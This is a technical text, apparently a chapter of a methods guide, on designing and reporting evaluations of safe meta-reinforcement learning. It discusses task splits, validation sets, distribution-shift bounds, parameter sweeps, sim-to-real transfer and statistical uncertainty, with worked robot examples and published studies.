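Training and test tasks can differ in dynamics, reward, layout, cost function or cost limit. The kind of difference affects what the agent has to learn and whether learning it is dangerous. *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for ordinary safe reinforcement learning by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), includes an example of a change in the cost function. A six-legged robot has to walk without letting certain feet touch the ground, and the number of forbidden feet rises from two to four over three difficulty levels.

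| Part that changes | Example | How the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Noise in the agent's movements (Ni and Kamgarpour) | From any movement, often without cost |
| Reward | Target speed (Li and colleagues) | From the rewards |
| Layout | Obstacles near the edge (Moeini and colleagues) | With sensors, or by running into them |
| Cost function | Forbidden feet (Tomilin and colleagues) | From the costs, unless somebody tells it |
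| Cost limit | 5 instead of 10 (Cho and Sun) | The experimenter supplies the number |

A robot without range sensors, like those of Moeini and colleagues, cannot detect a new obstacle from a distance, so even an excellent method will have some cost in its first episodes. An agent given a new cost limit has nothing to discover and only has to be able to act more or less cautiously on request.

One experiment can combine several kinds of split. In the grid world of Moeini and colleagues, the layouts shift towards the edge in testing, but the test cost limits (1 to 10) stay within the training range (1 to 15). Good results there support a claim about unusual layouts, but not about cost limits outside the training range, such as 0 or 30.

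### Harder or easier for safety

New test tasks are not necessarily more dangerous than training tasks. In the same grid world, the agent starts each episode at the centre, where most of the training obstacles are. If 25 distinct cells are drawn with the probabilities above, roughly five of the eight cells around the start hold an obstacle in training, but only about one does in testing. An agent that wanders near the start would therefore violate the constraints less on the test tasks, even without adapting. Its risk would rise later, when it searches the edge for the goal.

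The results of Tomilin and colleagues show that difficulty also depends on the method, since a series of levels can get steadily more dangerous for one algorithm but not for another. They trained agents on eight robot tasks at three levels, with a cost limit of 25. PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, ended within the limit on two of the eight tasks at level 1, one at level 2 and none at level 3. PPOLag, which adds an adjustable penalty for cost to PPO, stayed within the limit on seven tasks at level 1 and on all eight at levels 2 and 3, though it earned little reward.

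The experimenter can train one agent that ignores cost on the training tasks and another on the test tasks, with no limit on interaction, and compare their costs. If the cost is much lower on the test tasks, low violations there are weak evidence of safe adaptation. If it is below the cost limit, the test cannot distinguish a safe method from one that ignores cost. In two of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, even PPO, which ignores cost, stayed within the limit at level 1. One task had a low ceiling for a humanoid robot, and the other had hazards along a walker's path.

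### Cho and Sun's separate ranges

Cho and Sun published an early safe meta-reinforcement learning experiment with test tasks outside the training range. Their method, Meta-CPO, uses constrained policy optimization (CPO) in both loops of meta-training. In the inner loop, the policy's parameters φ move to the solution of a small optimisation problem:

$$\phi^{k+1}=\arg\max_{\phi}\ g^{\top}(\phi-\phi^{k})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\lVert\phi-\phi^{k}\rVert^{2}\le\delta,\quad J_c(\phi^{k})-d+a^{\top}(\phi-\phi^{k})\le 0.$$

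Here g and a are the directions in which reward and cost rise fastest, δ limits the size of the step, J_c is the expected cost and d is the limit on that cost. The update takes the step that adds the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within d. If no step of the permitted size can keep the predicted cost within d, the update only reduces cost.

In each iteration of meta-training, the algorithm samples five tasks and makes five such updates on each. The outer loop then adjusts the shared starting parameters to improve the average reward after adaptation, subject to a constraint on cost, which is also averaged over the tasks. This requires calculating how the result of the five updates depends on the starting parameters. Cho and Sun do this with differentiable convex programming, a technique for calculating how the solution of an optimisation problem changes with its inputs. Their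 software could not handle the usual measure of step size, which compares the action probabilities of the policies before and after an update, so they used the plain distance between the policies' parameters. They acknowledge that this can compromise CPO's guarantee of steady improvement.

The experiment has three environments. In two of them, a robot earns reward for running in a circle but must stay between walls, and in one of these it must also avoid hazards. In the third, it has to touch one button and avoid the other buttons and the hazards. Cho and Sun draw each task's parameters uniformly from these ranges:

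| Environment | Parameter | Meta-training | Meta-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Circle radius | 1.0–1.5 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Circle radius | 0.7–1.0 | 1.2–1.5 |
| | Number of hazards | 3–7 | 7–12 |
| | Cost limit | 10 | 5 |
| Both circle environments | Wall distance divided by radius | 0.65–0.75 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Point-Button | Number of buttons and of hazards | 3–6 each | 6–10 each |
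| | Range in which objects appear | 1.75–2.0 | 2.5–3.0 |

Some training and test ranges share an endpoint, such as 7 hazards, but each environment has at least one parameter whose two ranges don't overlap. So no test task can be identical to a training task.

It is less clear whether the test tasks are more dangerous. A larger circle might seem to loosen the constraint, because the walls move outwards with it. But suppose two parallel walls stand on either side of the centre, and s is their distance divided by the radius. A robot that follows the circle and ignores the walls then spends this share of each lap outside them:

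$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(s).$$

The share is 46% for s = 0.75, 55% for 0.65 and 63% for 0.55, whatever the radius. By this measure, only the smaller ratio makes the test tasks harder. But the larger circle has gentler curves and gives the robot more time to turn before it reaches a wall.

In Point-Button, the test tasks have more objects spread over a larger area. At the midpoints of the ranges, the number of buttons and hazards rises from 9 to 16, a factor of 1.8, while the area grows by a factor of about 2.2. The objects are about 17% less dense than in training, so a robot would meet fewer of them per metre, though it may have to travel further to reach the right button.

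Only the tighter cost limit is certain to make the constraint harder to satisfy. A starting policy with an expected cost of 8 is safe under the training limit of 10, but it exceeds the test limit of 5 by an average of 3 per episode until the first update. The update formula uses the test limit, so later policies are at least optimized for the correct limit.

The test curves show return and cost on the unseen tasks for Meta-CPO, CPO without meta-learning, and TRPO, which has no cost constraint, with and without meta-learning. Each curve is the mean over three random seeds, with the standard error. Cho and Sun report that Meta-CPO adapts to the tighter limit in Car-Circle-Hazard, where all the other methods are unstable or fail. This is encouraging evidence that a method can stay safe outside its training range. But the paper does not state how many test tasks the curves cover, so a reader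 cannot tell whether any of them had close to 12 hazards, and averaging could hide one dangerous task. The horizontal axis shows training iterations, so it is also unclear how many adaptation updates each point represents.

Changing the radius, walls, hazards and limit all at once makes it impossible to attribute a success or failure to any one of them. Four test sets would separate the effect of the new limit from that of the new layouts: old layouts with the old limit, old layouts with the new limit, new layouts with the old limit, and new layouts with the new limit. A method that failed only on the last set could handle each change alone but not both together.

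### When the distribution is narrow

The tested tasks can cover a narrower range than the possible tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour drew noise levels between 0 and 0.5 for their ten gridworld tasks from the Gaussian distribution N(0.3, 0.03). The second number in this notation can be either the standard deviation or the variance.

If 0.03 is the standard deviation, nearly all tasks have a noise level between 0.21 and 0.39. The chance that any of ten draws exceeds 0.45 is about 3 in a million. The experiment would then test safety at moderate noise but provide almost no evidence about safety near 0.5, although the stated range includes it.

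If 0.03 is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.17, and the chance that at least one of ten draws exceeds 0.45 is about 58%. The test set would probably also include a task with noise below 0.1. Ni and Kamgarpour put the variance second elsewhere in the paper, which suggests that 0.03 is the variance here too. A list of the ten sampled noise levels would resolve the ambiguity.

Even on the wider reading, there is a 42% chance that no test task comes near the upper end. Experimenters who want to know what happens at a noise level of 0.5 should include it deliberately, for example by adding a few fixed tasks at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and reporting them separately from the random ones. A mean over both would not estimate the expected cost under the distribution.

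### Keep some tasks for tuning

Every method has settings to choose, such as the step size, the weight on cost and when to stop meta-training. If experimenters choose them using results on the test tasks, information about those tasks leaks into the method, even though the agent never trained on them.

Suppose an experimenter tries 20 configurations on ten test tasks, and each configuration would breach the cost limit in 20% of all tasks. Each configuration has an 11% chance of completing the ten tasks without a breach. If the configurations fail independently, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them completes all ten without a breach. The experimenter would probably report that configuration as a method with no violations, even though it would breach the limit in two of ten new tasks on average. In practice, configurations tend to fail on the same difficult tasks, which weakens the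 effect but does not remove it.

The remedy is a third group of tasks, the *validation set*. The agent trains on the training tasks, and the experimenter compares configurations on the validation tasks. The experimenter uses the test tasks only after settling every choice, including the length of the adaptation period and the fraction used for the tail mean. If the experimenter then changes the method because of the test results, the old test set has become a validation set, and the experiment needs a new test set.

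If the test tasks lie outside the training range, the validation tasks should too, but they should not overlap with the test tasks. In Point-Circle, radii of 1.6 to 1.9 would be suitable because they lie between the training and test ranges. Validation tasks from inside the training range would not leak information about the test tasks, but they would favour configurations that work well on familiar tasks.

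Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. In a task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered one setting, which limits how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. The reward of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking a method that had beaten them before. For several methods, cost stayed close to its limit in most configurations while reward varied widely. Experimenters who pick the configuration with the highest reward among those that look safe on the test tasks may therefore overstate both reward and safety.

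Published papers often don't describe this part of the procedure. Moeini and colleagues tuned their baselines, which is good practice, but neither they nor Cho and Sun describe separate validation tasks. The two studies may not have tuned on test tasks, but readers can't rule it out.

### Task splits in benchmarks

Experimenters who use a benchmark with fixed training and test tasks don't have to invent their own split, and can't adjust it until their method does well. The best-known example in meta-reinforcement learning is *Meta-World* (2019), a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. It was a response to experiments in which the tasks were just different running speeds for the same robot. *Meta-World* argues that agents trained on such narrow distributions can't be expected to learn entirely new tasks faster.

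McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, describe the splits in a revised version:

- ML1 has a single kind of task, such as reaching, and only the positions of goals or objects vary.
- ML10 has ten kinds of task for training and five others for testing.
- ML45 has 45 kinds for training and five others for testing.
- ML25, a new set, has 25 kinds for training and is cheaper to run than ML45.

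Current methods perform better on ML1 than on ML10 and ML45. MAML performed about equally well with all three of the larger training sets, so adding training tasks did not help much by itself. McLean and colleagues conclude that future benchmarks should include tasks that fall between new positions and entirely new skills.

These splits can't be used for safety experiments without changes. *Meta-World+* measures the share of successful attempts, not cost. The agent adapts for ten episodes and is then scored on three episodes for each goal position. A safe version would need a cost function and a limit for each task, and a record of the ten adaptation episodes, which the current score excludes.

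Safe benchmarks have the opposite gap. *CRAX* has costs, limits and graded difficulty, but it defines no held-out tasks. Even when Tomilin and colleagues train agents on all three levels in turn, they compare them at level 3, which the agents have already trained on. An experimenter could build a split from the levels, for instance by training at levels 1 and 2 and testing at level 3, where the circle task has narrower boundaries and more hazards. The environments of Moeini and colleagues come closest to a safe benchmark with a built-in split. Their test tasks include held-out speeds and shifted layouts, but not new kinds of task.

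A fixed benchmark can also change without notice. New reward functions replaced the original ones in *Meta-World*, and later papers compared results from the two versions as if the rewards had not changed. McLean and colleagues reran one method, PaCo, on ten tasks. Its success rate was 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones. An undocumented change to a cost function could distort a safety comparison just as badly.

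### What a paper must state

Other researchers can reproduce a split only if they can generate the same tasks. A paper, or the code released with it, should therefore state:

- the distribution of every parameter in training, validation and testing, including whether the second number of a Gaussian is a standard deviation or a variance;
- how parameters depend on each other, as wall distance depends on radius in the circle tasks, and which tasks the generator rejects;
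- how many tasks each set contains, and the parameter values or random seeds of the test tasks;
- the cost function and cost limit in each phase;
- what the agent knows about the task, such as its limit, the position of the goal or the distance to obstacles;
- how many configurations the experimenters tried, and on which tasks;
- the version of the benchmark and simulator.

Small omissions can change the experiment. Moeini and colleagues define their obstacle probabilities with the distance from the centre, but their proof uses the squared distance. Someone who reimplemented the environment from the proof with α = 0.5 would put more than 99% of the probability for a single obstacle in the 37 inner cells in training and less than 0.01% in testing, instead of 72% and 23%. They also don't list which speeds they held out. If 0.5 or 1.0 was among them, that part of the test was extrapolation.

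For the wheeled robot, the following description is sufficient. Rooms measure 5 by 5 metres. There are 200 training rooms with 3 to 6 obstacles, 20 validation rooms with 7 or 8, and 30 test rooms with 9 to 12. Within each set, every obstacle count is equally likely. The generator places the start, the goal and the obstacles uniformly at random and rejects rooms without a clear path to the goal. The cost limit is 10 in all rooms, and the robot is given the limit but not the positions of the goal or the obstacles. The experimenters compared 12 configurations on the validation rooms and ran one of them on the test rooms. The released code contains the seeds of all 250 rooms and the simulator's version number.

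## Measure violations when tasks differ from those used in training

The tasks an agent meets in use may differ from those in its training and test sets. Such a *distribution shift* can change how often each kind of task occurs or introduce kinds that the test set did not contain. An experimenter can calculate the effect of changed frequencies from existing results, but must run further tests to measure violations on new kinds of task.

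### When dangerous tasks become more common

In the ten-room example, the robot's last adaptation episode costs 6 in nine rooms and 35 in the tenth. The mean is 8.9, so the robot appears to respect its limit of 10. Suppose that a share w of the rooms in use are as dangerous as the tenth, and the rest are like the other nine. The mean is then

$$6(1-w)+35w = 6+29w.$$

At w = 10%, this gives the 8.9 from the test. The mean reaches the limit at w = 4/29, or 13.8%, and is 14.7 at w = 30%. The robot behaves the same way in all three cases. A company could run into this problem if it tested the robot in newly built flats and then sold it to people with crowded old ones.

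Measures of excess also depend on the mixture of tasks, but they give an earlier warning. The mean positive excess is 25w, which is above zero as soon as any room breaches the limit. The mean cumulative excess over the eight episodes is 38 + 162w, which rises from 54.2 to 86.6 as w goes from 10% to 30%.

An experimenter who knows the proportions of tasks in use can *reweight* the test results by averaging them with those proportions as weights. A company that expects 30% of its customers to have crowded homes can compute the mean of 14.7 without running the robot again. Reweighting requires a separate result for each task or group of tasks. It also assumes that customers' crowded homes resemble the crowded rooms in the test. If the homes also have slippery floors, the reweighted mean will be wrong.

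### Two bounds for unknown proportions

Often nobody knows the proportions in use, but it may be possible to limit how far they differ from those in the test. Let p_i be the share of task i in the test, q_i its share in use, and X_i the agent's cost or excess on it. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_i |q_i-p_i|,$$

which is the total share that has to move between tasks to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a share from one task to another changes the mean by at most that share times the range of X, its largest value minus its smallest. Therefore

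$$\Big|\sum_i q_iX_i-\sum_i p_iX_i\Big|\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(p,q)\,(X_{\max}-X_{\min}).$$

When the share of dangerous rooms rises from 10% to 30%, the distance is 0.2 and the range is 29, so the mean can rise by at most 5.8. It rises by exactly that much, from 8.9 to 14.7, because the entire 20-point shift is from the rooms with the fewest violations to those with the most.

A different bound applies if no task becomes more than 1/a times as common as in the test. The highest possible mean then comes from giving the costliest task as much weight as this rule allows, then the next costliest, and so on until the weights add up to 1. Any other choice would leave weight on a cheaper task that could move to a costlier one. With N equally common test tasks, no weight may exceed 1/(aN), so the aN costliest tasks share all the weight equally. The worst mean is therefore the tail mean over the worst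 fraction a:

$$\max_{q_i\le p_i/a}\ \sum_i q_iX_i=\text{tail mean}_a.$$

With a = 0.2, each of the ten rooms can have at most five times its original weight of 0.1. The worst case puts half the weight on the room with cost 35 and half on a room with cost 6, which gives a mean cost of 20.5. This matches the tail mean over the worst fifth in the earlier section. With a = 1/3, the dangerous room can have at most 30% of the total weight, and the tail mean is again 14.7.

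The experimenter can also work backward from the limit to find how much more common a room can become before the tail mean exceeds it. In the example, the tail mean stays within the limit as long as no room becomes more than 1.38 times as common. Reporting 1.38 next to the mean of 8.9 would warn readers that a fairly small change in the mix of rooms could push the mean over the limit.

Both bounds work best for coarse descriptions of tasks, such as the share of crowded rooms, and become very weak for detailed ones. In the grid world of Moeini and colleagues, where obstacles shift from the centre to the edge, the total variation distance between the training and test distributions is 0.49 for the position of a single obstacle, and that obstacle is 9.6 times as likely to be in a given corner cell in testing. But a layout can have 25 obstacles. If the generator placed them independently, the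 distance between the distributions of whole layouts would be at least 0.99, and obstacles in all four corners would be over 8,000 times as likely. Episodes last at most 30 steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, so the total variation bound would allow mean cost to rise by nearly 30, which is almost the maximum possible cost of an episode.

Neither bound covers a kind of task that the experimenter never tested. Such a task has a share of zero in the test, which stays zero when multiplied by any growth factor, so the tail-mean bound applies only if the task never occurs. The total variation bound counts the task's share, but the range of X has to include its constraint cost, which nobody has measured.

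Suppose that 5% of the rooms in use are a new kind where the robot touches something at all 400 steps of an episode. The mean cost rises to 0.95 × 8.9 + 0.05 × 400 = 28.5, well above the tail mean of 20.5. The total variation bound can account for these rooms if the experimenter takes 400 as the largest possible cost, which gives 28.6, but the bound would be the same if the new rooms were harmless.

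### Sweep a parameter past the training range

To learn about tasks outside the test set, the experimenter can vary one task parameter in steps, from inside the training range to well beyond it, and let the same trained agent adapt at each step. In this *shift sweep*, the limit, the length of the adaptation period and the other parameters stay fixed. Cho and Sun's ranges test one region outside the training range and change several parameters at once, so they cannot show where failure begins.

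Suppose the obstacles in the wheeled robot's rooms are moving carts, which sometimes hit the robot even when it is parked. The robot trained with 3 to 6 carts. The experimenter tests it in 30 rooms at each of seven levels, with eight adaptation episodes per room.

| Carts | Mean cumulative excess | Rooms over the limit in any adaptation episode | Rooms where the returned policy is over the limit | Rooms with no policy within the limit |
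|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 38 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 71 | 28 | 6 | 1 |
| 14 | 126 | 30 | 14 | 9 |
| 16 | 190 | 30 | 24 | 21 |

At 8 carts, just outside the training range, the robot already breaches its limit in 13 rooms while it adapts, although the returned policies look safe in nearly all rooms up to 10 carts. The mean cumulative excess at 8 carts is almost five times that at 6. A plot should show cumulative excess and the share of rooms over the limit against the number of carts, with the training range shaded.

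The sweep provides measured results for the new tasks, so reweighting can also include them. If 70% of a customer's rooms have 6 carts and 30% have 12, the expected cumulative excess is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 71 = 23.4.

The experimenter can use the last column to avoid blaming the method for impossible tasks. At 16 carts, the returned policy breaches the limit in 24 rooms, but in 21 of these no policy could have met it. The method fails in 3 of the 9 rooms where success was possible. Once most rooms have no policy within the limit, cumulative excess mainly measures how dangerous the rooms are, so the plot should mark where this begins, here between 14 and 16 carts.

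In a small grid with known dynamics, dynamic programming that minimizes only cost gives the exact lowest expected cost. If this value is above the limit, no policy can meet the limit. In larger environments, the experimenter has to rely on the earlier check of training a separate agent on each task. If that agent stays above the limit, the search may have been too short, so the experimenter should label the column "none found".

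In this test, an agent can often meet the limit by doing nothing. A parked robot in a room with fixed obstacles commits no violations, so the experimenter should also require a minimum reward, such as reaching the goal in most episodes.

Second, a policy trained on one room can learn where its hazards are, but an adapting agent has to find them. If 25 obstacles lie uniformly at random among 81 cells, entering a new cell adds 0.31 to the cost on average, so a limit of 1 allows about three new cells per episode. An agent that knew the map might reach the goal at no cost. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method over a range of cost limits and found that most violations occurred at limits near zero, which even a small cost can exceed.

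Varying only one parameter can also miss dangerous combinations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, varied the pole length, pole mass and cart mass in a task where a cart must swing a pole upright. Their method, CASRL, starts from a model trained with all three at 0.6 (in metres or kilograms) and adapts to values between 0.2 and 1.0. They plotted violations as heatmaps over this space and found that most occurred at the corners, where the dynamics differ most from those of the starting model. In a second task, where a robot arm feeds a patient, most violations occurred when the patient's head moved quickly towards the robot.

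Random test sets usually miss such corners. With three uniformly distributed parameters, only 0.8% of tasks have all three in the outer tenth at either end of their ranges, so a set of 30 tasks has about a 21% chance of containing one. A sweep that holds two parameters at their middle values never reaches a corner. Adding the eight corner tasks to the test set by hand takes little effort. Chen and colleagues' heatmaps cover the same ranges the agent had adapted to, so they show where a method is weakest inside those ranges but not what happens outside them.

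### The first episodes under shift

Differences between the new task and the training tasks affect the early adaptation episodes most, because meta-training determines how the agent behaves before it has data from the new task. This behavior is a good start if the tasks are similar, but otherwise the agent may confidently do the wrong thing until it learns from its own violations.

Suppose the robot's costs over eight episodes are 12, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 6 and 6 in a familiar room, and 45, 33, 21, 13, 9, 7, 6 and 6 in an unfamiliar one. With a limit of 10 per episode, the cumulative excess is 2 in the familiar room and 72 in the unfamiliar one. Scoring only the returned policy would show no effect of the shift, because the costs in the last two episodes are the same in both rooms.

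Some safety mechanisms also begin to work only after the first episode. In their work on algorithm distillation, Kwon and colleagues propose A-Lag, which makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. This correction starts at zero on every new task and grows after each episode that exceeds the limit, so it has no effect in the first episode. They report a lower mean episode cost with A-Lag than without it in all five of their environments, but this mean includes the later episodes, in which the correction can act.

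The barrier method in the *Latent Q-Barrier* paper acts from the first step. A learned critic predicts how much cost will follow each candidate action, and the agent becomes less likely to choose actions that would exceed its remaining cost limit. However, the critic learned from training tasks, so its predictions may be poor at the start of a very different task. The summary of results compares costs "after a short context window". The formal objective limits only the average cost over all test episodes, which is weaker than the limit Moeini and colleagues place on every episode.

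Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) show in *MESA* that harm can occur before the first episode on the plot. They trained a safety critic on recorded data from environments with different dynamics, then adapted it to a test environment with new dynamics. In one task, the training poles were 0.4 to 0.8 long and the test pole was 1. In two others, a simulated running robot had lost power in one joint. The agent then learned its task in the test environment, and a separate recovery policy took over whenever the critic's risk estimate for an action was too high.

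Luo and colleagues counted cumulative violations during this last phase, averaged over five random seeds. They report up to half as many violations as earlier methods, with the clearest advantage for the two running robots. But the critic had first adapted to a dataset from the test environment itself, which a random policy had collected. The violations in that dataset do not appear in the curves:

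| Test environment | Recorded steps | Violations in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | about 200 | 36 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 40,000 | 11,200 |

The two counts are not directly comparable because each episode in the last phase ended at the first violation and added at most one to the total, while the random policy continued after a violation and could add many. The data collection still belongs to the adaptation period because the policy was interacting with the test task.

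Luo and colleagues suggest that such data might come from accident logs of earlier deployments. If the logs already exist, using them causes no new harm. But for a robot whose joint has just failed, someone would have to collect the data. Using a quarter of the HalfCheetah data worked nearly as well as using all of it and would reduce the uncounted violations to roughly 600, but performance fell with less data. The comparison with an agent that ignores safety is also uneven, because that agent needed no such dataset.

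Low violation counts in this study did not always mean safe adaptation, either. An earlier method called CARL mostly satisfied the constraints with the two running robots but made little progress on the task. Similarly, the violation rate of Chen and colleagues' feeding robot jumped early in training, because the robot could not reach the patient until it learned to move its arm. Plotting reward next to violations reveals such cases.

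Chen and colleagues measured violations during and after adaptive training, with ten random seeds. Their violation rate is the share of time steps in an episode at which the agent is unsafe. Like any count of unsafe steps, it does not measure how severe the violations are. The feeding robot takes 10 steps per second, so a rate of 1% could mean a tenth of a second of contact every ten seconds.

The rate also leaves out when violations happen. Timing matters here because the patient's movements change at the start of each episode, when CASRL's record for inferring them is empty. Plotting violations against steps since the start of the episode would show whether they happen before the agent has worked out how the patient moves. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out the related limitation that CASRL infers the current conditions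 but does not forecast how they will change.

### Costs in every episode, averaged over limits

Moeini and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on adaptation to shifted tasks, because they plot the cost of every test episode, including the first. Their method, SCARED, uses a transformer that receives the interaction history and the remaining cost allowance. Meta-training penalises the amount by which each episode's cost exceeds the limit, and adjusts the penalty weight based on the episode with the highest cost.

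They tested the grid world and two navigation environments on edge layouts, and the two running robots at held-out speeds. They ran 50 episodes per task in the grid world and 20 in the others. For each environment, they used 100 different cost limits, between 1 and 10 in the grid world, 10 and 50 in navigation, and 0 and 5 in running.

SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the episodes in all five environments. The transformer that imitates a safe algorithm improved its return in navigation but did not reduce its cost. Xu and Zhu's method earned higher returns with the running robots without reducing violations, even though it updated its parameters on each test task. This result is a useful check on the anytime safety that Xu and Zhu report in their own experiments, although a method may do worse in environments it was not designed for.

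The curves of cost against episode number are averaged over test tasks and all 100 limits, so they do not show which limits the agent breached. In the grid world, the average limit is about 5.5. An agent that ignored its limit and always had a cost of 5 would look safe in these curves, yet it would exceed the roughly 44% of limits that are below 5.

A second set of plots solves this problem by showing the highest episode cost of a run against the limit. SCARED's highest cost follows the limit closely, and Moeini and colleagues report that nearly all episodes respect it. This is much stronger evidence than a score of the final policy because the highest cost covers every episode, including the first. However, it is still averaged over tasks, so good layouts can hide a bad one, and it doesn't show whether a run exceeded the limit once or thirty times. Reporting cumulative excess for each task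 would address both problems.

The environment would also suit a sweep over degrees of task shift. The formula for obstacle probabilities multiplies the distance from the centre by −0.5 in training and 0.5 in testing. An experimenter could vary this factor from −0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.25, which would include uniformly scattered obstacles at 0 and extend well beyond the published test. The sweep would show whether, and at what point, the riskier search near the edge outweighs the safer start at the centre.

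### From simulation to real robots

Every task on a real robot differs somewhat from its simulated version, because no simulator reproduces friction, motors and delays exactly. A common precaution is *domain randomization*, which trains one policy across many simulated versions of the robot with different physical parameters. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail even if every simulator is nearly right.

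In a numerical version of their example, an agent chooses once between a bold and a cautious action. Either may lead to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. In all the simulators, the bold action leads there with probability 0.55 and the cautious one with probability 0.50. In reality, both probabilities are 0.05 higher. With γ = 0.9 and a cost limit of 4.95, the bold action has an expected discounted cost of 0.55 × 9 = 4.95 in simulation, so the agent chooses it for its higher reward. Its real expected cost is 0.60 × 9 = 5.4, which exceeds the limit. Reweighting the simulators would not reveal the problem, because they all share the same error.

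The paper's bound on the real cost does cover this case. For a policy π, it is

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D(\pi).$$

Here C_sim is the average cost over the simulators, and L measures how sharply expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. The last factor is the average distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, over the states and actions the policy visits. In the example, the added term equals the missing 0.45. Unlike the bounds on reweighted tasks, this bound can cover a task that nobody tested, provided that its dynamics are close to the simulated ones at every step, but calculating it requires knowing the real dynamics.

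SPiDR replaces the unknown distance with the disagreement between simulators. At each step of training, several simulators with different parameters predict the next state, and the algorithm adds the variance of their predictions, times a weight λ, to the cost. The policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators are unreliable. If deterministic simulators all made the same mistake, they would agree and the added cost would be zero. The theory excludes such cases by assuming a minimum spread in the predictions. It also assumes that some policy can meet the limit with the added cost included.

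The real-world experiments used a remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car's cost was its kinetic energy when it hit an obstacle, plus 1 for each step outside the permitted area. The Go1's cost was 1 for each step in which any joint entered the outer part of its range, where the legs might collide. Each policy had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1, and the results are means over five training seeds. SPiDR met the cost limit on both robots. Domain randomization met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the real robots.

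Other simple remedies also failed on the car. Training with a lower cost limit, even zero, reduced the constraint cost on the real car, but not enough. In a simulated version of the task, widening the training range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9 did not make the policy safe in a more realistic simulator. Varying the training tasks more widely therefore does not remove the need to measure violations on shifted tasks.

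In six simulated tasks, the test conditions included changes that the training simulators lacked. For example, joint damping stayed at its normal value in training but fell to as little as 60% of that value in testing. SPiDR kept mean cost within the limit in all six tasks, while domain randomization exceeded it in every one. The paper also compares reward with the best performance achievable in the test environment, which helps readers judge whether a method stays within the limit merely by acting cautiously.

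These results concern *zero-shot* transfer, in which the policy does not learn on the real robot, so the measured cost is that of the starting policy. The experiment is therefore relevant to the first episodes of a meta-test, but it does not measure the policies that later updates might produce. A mean over a few trials can also hide one hard crash. The Go1's cost does not count falls, although the paper reports separately that SPiDR completed all its trials without falling.

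The real robots were also used to choose the weight λ. The recommended procedure starts with a large λ, tests the policy on the robot, and lowers λ until the real cost is close to the limit. The first deployment can be safe, but each later test deliberately moves closer to the limit and may exceed it. An experimenter who tunes a method this way should also record the cost of the tuning runs, because they took place on the machine that the limit was meant to protect.

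## Estimate how uncertain the measurement is

A violation figure depends on which agents, tasks and episodes the experimenter ran, so repeating the experiment would give a different figure, even if the new tasks came from the same distribution.

### Seeds, tasks and episodes

Results vary for three reasons. Meta-training is stochastic, so each random seed produces a different agent. The test tasks are sampled at random from the task distribution. Episodes on the same task also differ because the policy and the environment are stochastic.

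Suppose the cost of the returned policy has a standard deviation of 2 between agents, 6 between rooms and 10 between episodes in the same room. The experimenter meta-trains S agents, tests each in the same N rooms, and runs E episodes per room. If the three kinds of variation are independent, the standard error of the mean cost is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{S}+\frac{6^2}{N}+\frac{10^2}{SNE}}.$$

With 3 agents, 30 rooms and 100 episodes per room, the experiment has 9,000 episodes and a standard error of 1.6. Running ten times as many episodes per room would leave the standard error at 1.6, but doubling the number of rooms would lower it to 1.4. Treating all 9,000 episodes as independent would give 0.12, which is 13 times too small.

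Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%. Thousands of episodes in 30 rooms are only 30 draws from the task distribution. More episodes improve the cost estimate for each of those rooms but provide no information about rooms outside the test set.

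Repeated episodes in the same room can also depend on each other. All evaluation episodes of one returned policy are affected by the same chance events in the adaptation run that produced it. To measure how much adaptation varies, the experimenter has to reset the agent and repeat the whole run.

The shaded band in a plot often shows only the spread between seeds. If three agents trained with different seeds have mean costs of 8.8, 8.9 and 9.0 in the ten-room example, the standard error over seeds is 0.06. But nine of the rooms have a cost of about 6 and one has a cost of about 35, so the standard error over rooms is 2.9. All three agents were tested in the same ten rooms, so a band over seeds cannot show how much the result would change with ten different rooms.

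The kind of variation that matters depends on the claim. A paper claiming that a method produces safe agents needs to account for variation between seeds, which a company can ignore if it copies one trained agent onto all its robots. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run as a stand-in for the variation between independent runs. With the run-to-run variation it measured, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 100.

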